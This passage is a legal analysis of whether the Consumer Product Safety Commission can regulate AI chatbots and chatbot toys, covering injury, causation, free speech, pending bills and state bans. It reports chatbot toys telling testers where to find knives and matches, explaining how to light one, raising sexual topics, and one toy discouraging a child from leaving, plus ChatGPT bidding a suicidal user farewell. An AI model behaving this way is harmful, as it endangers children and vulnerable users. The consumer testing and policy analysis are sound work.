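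Product liability law and the CPSA also cover different things. Cars, guns and medicines are products in an injury lawsuit, but the CPSA excludes them. *Garcia* treated one app as a product for some claims and not for others, whereas the Commission would need to determine whether a chatbot is a consumer product before using any of its powers. A ruling like *Garcia* could still help the Commission a little, as evidence that people now commonly think of apps as products.

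### Is the harm an injury?

The statute's definition of risk of injury includes death and doesn't use the word "physical". A suicide is a death, however it comes about. Feldman doesn't deny this in his speech, and he would have to base any objection to a suicide case on causation. The meaning of "injury" matters mainly when nobody has died or suffered bodily harm.

The best textual argument for covering some of those cases is the word "illness" in the same definition. Most people would call psychosis or severe depression a serious illness. The phrase "mental illness" was common in 1972, so Congress could have written "physical illness" if it wanted to exclude mental illness, but it didn't.

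The reply is that "illness" comes after "death" and "personal injury", and courts often read a word in a list in light of the words around it. Section 37's list of injuries, almost all of them physical, and fifty years of practice also support reading "illness" as physical illness.

That practice is less clear-cut than Feldman suggests, however. The Commission limits lead in children's products largely to prevent developmental harm, because lead damages children's brains, which can lower their intelligence and affect their behavior. Feldman could answer that a child has to swallow or breathe in the lead, so the harm starts with a physical process in the body. But then "physical" describes how a product causes harm, not the kind of harm, and the agency already deals with mental effects.

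The October lawsuits against OpenAI illustrate what each reading would cover. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states allege that ChatGPT assisted with suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, gave poor tax advice and harmed people's critical thinking. The first two can lead to death or bodily injury. Delusions might qualify as an illness if they were serious enough. Bad tax advice isn't an injury under any plausible reading, and weaker critical thinking probably isn't either. Loneliness and an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot aren't injuries unless they lead to illness.

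So Feldman's reading seems too narrow when the harm is a diagnosable mental illness, but about right for most other emotional harm. No court appears to have decided this question under the CPSA.

### Does the chatbot cause it?

Suppose a chatbot tells someone to dry wet clothes by draping them over a space heater, and the house burns down. The injury is physical, but the heater set fire to the clothes and a person put them there. This resembles the GPS watch problem that Commission staff left unresolved in 2019.

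Feldman's test is whether the product's "physical characteristics or operation" proximately caused the harm. Lawyers could dispute whether "physical" also applies to "operation". If it does, a hosted chatbot almost always falls outside the test. Otherwise, the fire might well count, because producing replies is how a chatbot operates.

The term "proximately caused" comes from injury lawsuits, where courts ask whether the harm was a foreseeable result and whether someone else's act broke the chain of events. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as such a break, with exceptions. The facts in some chatbot cases challenge that tradition. Zane Shamblin told ChatGPT at around 4am that it was time to end his life, and ChatGPT replied with what reads as an affectionate farewell, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). In *Garcia*, Conway found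 it plausible that the companies created a foreseeable risk of harm.

The causal chain from chatbot to injury is longer when the user commits a crime. Plaintiffs in three suits blame ChatGPT for helping the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replies that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting.

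The CPSA's language is looser than Feldman's. The Act's stated purpose is to protect the public against unreasonable risks of injury "associated with" consumer products, and its definition of risk of injury doesn't mention proximate cause. The Commission also acts on injuries that happen only because a person does something unwise. For example, it requires cigarette lighters to be child-resistant because young children play with them and start fires. Feldman's defenders could respond that the lighter still produces the flame that causes the injury.

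A book recall is a better precedent for chatbots. In early 2011, the publisher Oxmoor House recalled about 950,000 home improvement books in cooperation with the Commission, because errors in their wiring instructions could lead readers to give themselves a shock or start a fire. The hazard was in the content, not the paper or binding, and it could hurt people only if they followed the instructions. The recall counts against the claim that the CPSC never regulates content.

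This is only one recall, and no court had to rule on it because the publisher cooperated. A printed book is also plainly an article. But the recall is another sign that the Commission's reach doesn't simply follow product liability law. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia strictly liable, although two readers who relied on the book had needed liver transplants.

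Because the Commission acts to prevent future injuries, it wouldn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, as a family suing over that death would. It would have to show that the chatbot creates a risk, which could still be difficult. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will die by suicide whatever the chatbot says, and people in crisis may be especially likely to talk to one. A count of deaths among users would therefore prove little. The Commission would need evidence that the chatbot increases users' risk of suicide, perhaps from comparing versions with different safeguards.

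### Free speech

The First Amendment might limit the Commission even if a chatbot were a consumer product and its harm an injury. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, Character Technologies argued in *Garcia* that courts have consistently dismissed claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The company also argued that its users have a right to receive what the chatbot writes.

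Conway let the company assert its users' First Amendment rights but was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage". Goldman finds this baffling, since speech is words strung together. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech* (2025) also criticizes the ruling. Both are probably right that most chatbot output will get some First Amendment protection, but that wouldn't make companies immune from every claim. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow of a man killed at Florida State University argues that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct.

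The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle for the Commission than for a private plaintiff, because a federal agency would be telling a company in advance what its chatbot may say. A standard that limited how often a chatbot gives instructions for self-harm would regulate content directly. Courts usually uphold such a rule only if the government shows that it serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Preventing children's deaths is surely a compelling interest, so the dispute would mostly be about whether the rule was narrow enough.

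Design rules, such as requiring a notice that the user is talking to a machine or a working button for reporting problems, would be safer. Goldman thinks even mandatory age checks are unconstitutional. But a month after *Garcia*, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites. That weakens his argument, though a general-purpose chatbot is very different from a pornographic website.

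### Who decides what the statute means

Under the 1984 *Chevron* decision, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. A future Commission therefore couldn't win merely by showing that "article" might include software.

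*Loper Bright* also means courts owe no deference to Feldman's interpretation. They can still give weight to a view an agency has held consistently for a long time, so it matters whether the mandate has "always" meant physical injury.

A broad rule would also have to contend with *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court required "clear congressional authorization" before an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance. Setting a safety standard for every chatbot in the country could well count as such a power. The CPSA never mentions software, CPSC staff acknowledged in 2021 that no statute specifically authorizes the agency to regulate AI, and a company challenging the rule could quote Feldman's phrase "novel expansion." A recall of one children's app after several injuries would be much less vulnerable to this argument, though the Commission would still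 have to show that the app is an article.

The narrow reading is much less likely to end up in court, because an agency that thinks it lacks jurisdiction doesn't act, and judges rarely review a decision not to enforce. A petition for a rule can get it there. When the Environmental Protection Agency refused a petition to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, partly because it thought it had no authority over them, the Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that it did have that authority. A parents' group could petition the Commission for a rule on chatbots. If the Commission refused because it thought a chatbot isn't a consumer product, a court could review that reading. But if the group won, the Commission would only have to reconsider the petition, and could still deny it for other reasons.

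## AI chatbot toys as the test case

A talking teddy bear is a consumer product under any reading of the CPSA, so regulating it doesn't require settling whether software is an "article". The only questions left are what counts as an injury and when the toy has caused it. AI toys are also the only AI products that senators have asked the Commission about directly.

### What the toys told testers

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, has published a report on dangerous toys every year for four decades. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys with chatbots in them and tested three, because the fourth couldn't hold an internet connection. Curio's Grok is a $99 stuffed rocket for ages 3 to 12, unrelated to xAI's chatbot of the same name. Miko 3 is a $199 robot on wheels for ages 5 to 10. FoloToy's Kumma is a $99 teddy bear with no stated age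 range, and it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default.

The researchers asked about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence. They questioned each toy at the start of a conversation and again later in longer ones, some up to an hour, because chatbots' safeguards tend to weaken as a conversation goes on. No children took part. The toys didn't always give the same answer to the same question, so the tests show what a toy can say but not how often it would say it to a child.

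Grok refused most of the questions about dangerous objects. Miko 3, set for a five-year-old, said matches might be "in the kitchen drawer or near the fireplace". Kumma told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. When they switched Kumma to another company's model, Mistral Large, it said matches were for grown-ups and then explained in four steps how to light one. In long conversations using GPT-4o, Kumma also discussed sexual practices in detail and brought up explicit topics the researcher hadn't mentioned. Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to ask such questions the way they did.

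OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its Kumma bear. By mid-December 2025, Kumma was back on sale and no longer explained how to light matches, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. There was apparently no recall, but FoloToy had made much the same repair that one would have required.

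PIRG tested seven toys in 2026. This time, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). But the $120 GoLabs AI Panda gave "a detailed 10-point list" of places to find knives and explained how to light a match. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, marketed for children as young as 3, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row, although Alilo had promised a "rigorous" review after the first failure. It also told testers where to look for bleach, batteries and plastic bags. Kumma's improvement suggests that companies can fix these problems, but nothing forced Alilo or GoLabs to do so.

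### The senators' questions

On January 15, 2026, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey wrote to Feldman about AI toys. (The letter's header misprints the year as 2025.) They asked four questions, which the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Klobuchar, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys* reproduces in full:

1. What has the Commission done to ensure that AI toys are safe for young children?
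2. What has it done to track them, and how many are circulating in the United States?
3. What independent safety testing, if any, do they go through before sale?
4. What additional authority, if any, does the Commission need from Congress?

Feldman replied with his narrow reading of the Commission's authority. In his Toy Fair speech, he didn't ask Congress for more.

Nobody seems to have a good answer to the second question. According to a letter from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), a search for "AI toys" on Amazon returned more than 2,000 results. In November 2026, child safety groups counted more than 50 AI toys on the site. Many of the search results presumably weren't chatbot toys, and neither figure shows how many of these toys are in people's homes.

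The third question is easier. Independent laboratories test toys against existing federal rules, and none of those rules covers what a toy says.

### A toy that explains how to light a match

Suppose a plush toy tells a five-year-old that the matches are in the kitchen drawer and explains how to strike one. The child tries it and burns a hand. The burn is clearly a physical injury, so the remaining question under Feldman is whether the toy's "physical characteristics or operation" proximately caused it.

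A manufacturer would argue that the toy didn't cause the injury, because the match burned the child, a parent left it within reach, and an older sibling could have given the same explanation. But the toy works by talking, and it's easy to foresee that a young child will follow instructions from a toy that calls itself a friend. A five-year-old is much less able than an adult chatbot user to judge whether the advice is dangerous. The case for causation therefore seems stronger here than for almost any stand-alone chatbot, and the Commission could arguably accept it without abandoning Feldman's test.

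#### Is it a defect?

An AI chatbot toy that tells children how to light a match probably has a design defect. Under the Commission's regulations, a product can have a design defect if its operation or use creates a risk of injury, even if it works as intended. Instructions for lighting a match add nothing to a toy's usefulness, and the children at risk are too young to understand the danger. The risk isn't obvious to parents either, since they can't find it by inspecting the toy in a shop.

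A toy that only says plastic bags are in the kitchen is a weaker case, because many children already know that. FoloToy could also have argued in 2025 that its Kumma bear was safe as shipped, because the instructions for lighting a match came from a model that a user had to select. The counterargument is that FoloToy offered that choice and could expect customers to use it.

To order a recall, the Commission would also have to show that the defect creates a substantial risk of injury. PIRG's researchers were adults who asked about matches deliberately, so the Commission would want to know how often children ask and how often the toy answers. The best evidence would be conversation logs, where companies keep them. (Curio says it keeps transcripts for up to 90 days.) The severity of the harm would help the Commission's case, since a child playing with matches can burn down a house.

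#### Is a report due before anyone is hurt?

Section 15(b) requires a company to report an AI chatbot toy to the CPSC if the company's information reasonably supports the conclusion that the toy has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, even if no one has been injured. Nest Labs, for example, recalled its smoke alarms when no incidents had been reported.

At Toy Fair, Feldman reminded manufacturers to report if they "receive reports of harm". That's narrower than what the statute requires, and a toy maker that relied on it might wait too long. PIRG's published results gave FoloToy, and any American importer or retailer of Kumma that knew of them, a detailed description of the problem. A cautious company would have investigated within the ten working days that the regulations ordinarily allow, and then reported. It could have denied in the report that any defect existed. The Commission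 normally keeps such reports confidential, so the public can't tell whether anyone filed one.

#### Does the toy standard cover it?

No. The standard limits how loud a talking toy can be, but not what it can say.

ASTM could change this by revising the standard. Feldman has asked the industry to write standards "consistent with our statutory construction". That seems to allow a requirement that toys refuse to explain how to start fires, but not one about emotional attachment. Miko 3 sometimes discouraged researchers from leaving, and once responded to "I want to play with my friends" by playing a nursery rhyme video. Under Feldman's reading, the Commission could not act on this behavior unless it led to a physical injury.

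### What the injury data could detect

In the same speech, Feldman said that the Commission's injury surveillance and incident data had shown "no evidence to date" of real-world injuries to children from AI in toys. This may well be true. PIRG's tests found disturbing conversations rather than injuries, and the deaths mentioned in the senators' letter followed conversations with chatbots that weren't in toys.

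But the data would miss many injuries like the one in the matches example. The Commission's main surveillance system, the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), collects records from a sample of about 100 hospital emergency departments. Commission staff can link an injury to a toy only if somebody mentions the toy and the hospital writes it down. If a child were burned by a match, the hospital would probably record the match but not the toy.

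The sample is also small. Each hospital represents roughly 50 across the country, so if AI toys contributed to 50 emergency visits in a year, the Commission should expect to see about one. Even with perfect records, the chance of seeing none would be more than one in three. Murray and colleagues point out that emergency room figures for toys also leave out children who go to a doctor's office or get no medical care.

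Company reports could fill some of the gap. But if toy makers think they need to report only actual harm, the Commission won't hear about dangerous answers that haven't hurt anyone yet. Feldman is modernizing NEISS with AI tools and a large new supply of electronic health records. That should help the Commission detect injuries such as battery burns, which a doctor would connect to the toy, but it can't reveal harm from a conversation that nobody mentioned to the doctor.

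The lack of recorded injuries is therefore a reasonable argument against an emergency order under section 12, but it's poor evidence that the toys are safe, particularly since many of them are new.

### Two bills in Congress

Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, introduced the AI Children's Toy Safety Act, H.R. 8382, which would ban making, importing, selling or distributing any children's toy or childcare article with an AI chatbot in it, and would enforce the ban through the CPSA. In *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2026), his office cites privacy, addictive play and explicit content as reasons.

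None of those reasons is a physical injury. Moore's bill would have the Commission enforce a ban aimed at harms that Feldman says it can't evaluate. The Commission wouldn't have to evaluate them, because Congress would already have done so, and inspectors would only need to check whether a toy contained a chatbot. The bill suggests that Moore thinks a ban needs a new law, but it doesn't suggest that the Commission has no authority over these toys today. In 2008, Congress banned three phthalates (chemicals that soften plastic) in children's toys, and the Commission later added five more by rule.

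Senators Tammy Duckworth and Lisa Murkowski have a milder proposal. The substitute text for the *Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act of 2026* (Duckworth, 2026) would have the National Academies begin a study of AI toys within six months. Within two years, the FTC and the Commission would send Congress a joint plan with recommendations for laws, standards and labels. The text sets no deadline for finishing the study, so the agencies might have to write their plan without it.

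The study would cover the risk of injury, "including physical, mental, emotional, and social injury". That phrase is weak evidence of what "injury" means in a statute from 1972. Supporters of broad authority could still quote it to argue that injury isn't limited to bodies, and opponents could answer that Duckworth needed to list the other kinds because the word doesn't normally include them.

In *Duckworth-Murkowski Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children from Dangers of AI Toys* (2026), Duckworth's office cites the Commission's statement that it lacks explicit authority over non-physical hazards, and says the bill "would close this gap". The bill would not close it directly, because its text gives the Commission no new power over toys. In March, Duckworth and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had already urged the FTC to investigate toy companies for deceptive marketing and violations of children's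 privacy law.

The Duckworth-Murkowski bill cleared the Senate Commerce Committee on August 5, 2026, and then needed a vote in the full Senate. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. Both will lapse if they haven't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

### State bans and retailers

States have moved faster. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's ban on AI chatbot toys on November 24, 2026 (King, *New York bans AI chatbot toys*, 2026). The law (S.9408A/A.11144B) bars companies from making, distributing or selling toys with built-in AI chatbots in the state for five years. It takes effect 90 days after signing, about February 22, 2027, which is after the holiday season. The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 per day for each violation, according to the governor's announcement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five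 Years* (2026).

California's restrictions start earlier, on January 1, 2027. They pause sales of AI chatbot toys for children under 16, according to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026).

Maryland legislators proposed regulating the toys instead of banning them. Their bill, introduced on February 12, 2026, would require manufacturers to assess a toy's safety before selling it, and would prohibit the toy from producing content that is sexual, violent, emotionally manipulative or "instructional about harmful behaviors", in the words of Crowell & Moring. A toy would have to switch to a safe mode when it received harmful or unfamiliar input. Penalties could reach $50,000 per violation, and the state could require recalls. The bill would directly address the matches example but still allow a toy like the improved Kumma. It probably hasn't become law, since TechSpot's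 *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots* (2026) describes New York as the second state to act, after California.

Some retailers stopped selling certain AI toys without waiting for the bans. In November 2026, Amazon, Target, Walmart and Macy's removed the Contixo AI Pixie Paw, a plush cat that had described firing squads and massacres to NBC News reporters. Amazon and Walmart also dropped the GoLabs panda and the Alilo bunny, and Macy's dropped the bunny. TechSpot links these decisions to findings that NBC News had sent the retailers, but *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) credits a watchdog group's report. Macy's said it had received no customer complaints about the toys. Amazon also plans to restrict AI toy sales for customers in places that ban the toys.

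Unlike a recall, removing a listing doesn't warn or compensate families who already own the toy. On November 23, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of all AI chatbot toys, warn earlier buyers and offer refunds. Those are roughly the remedies the Commission can order under section 15. A store that withdraws a toy because it might hurt children should also consider whether it has to report the toy under section 15(b).

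### Whether a federal standard would override the states

For now, the state laws don't conflict with any federal safety standard. Section 26 of the CPSA overrides a state's requirements for a product's performance, contents, design or labeling only when a federal standard covers the same risk of injury, and the toy standard doesn't cover what chatbots say. Feldman's decision not to regulate non-physical harm probably doesn't displace state law either. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards on boats didn't block an injury lawsuit under state law.

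That would change if ASTM added a rule against dangerous instructions and the rule became part of the federal toy standard. States could then keep their own requirements for the same risk only if those requirements were identical or the Commission granted an exemption. A state can get an exemption by showing that its rule gives significantly more protection without unduly burdening interstate commerce. The 2008 act also protects state toy rules, but only those already in force when Congress passed it.

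A Maryland-style rule on harmful instructions would be vulnerable, though its limits on emotional manipulation might survive. The bans in New York and California are harder to predict. Manufacturers would argue that a ban on embedded chatbots sets a requirement for a toy's contents or design and covers the same risk as the federal rule. The states would answer that they were also worried about explicit conversations and children's emotional development, which a federal rule about matches doesn't cover.

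Under Feldman's interpretation of the CPSA, "risk of injury" means only physical injury, so a federal standard could override only state requirements aimed at physical injury, and states would remain free to regulate psychological harm. If the Commission read the term more broadly, it could protect children from more kinds of harm, but its standards could also displace more state law.

Congress could settle the preemption question by writing its own clause. Duckworth's text doesn't contain one, and the study and plan it calls for wouldn't override state law. Moore's ban would largely duplicate the state bans, although California's covers toys for older children than federal toy rules usually do.
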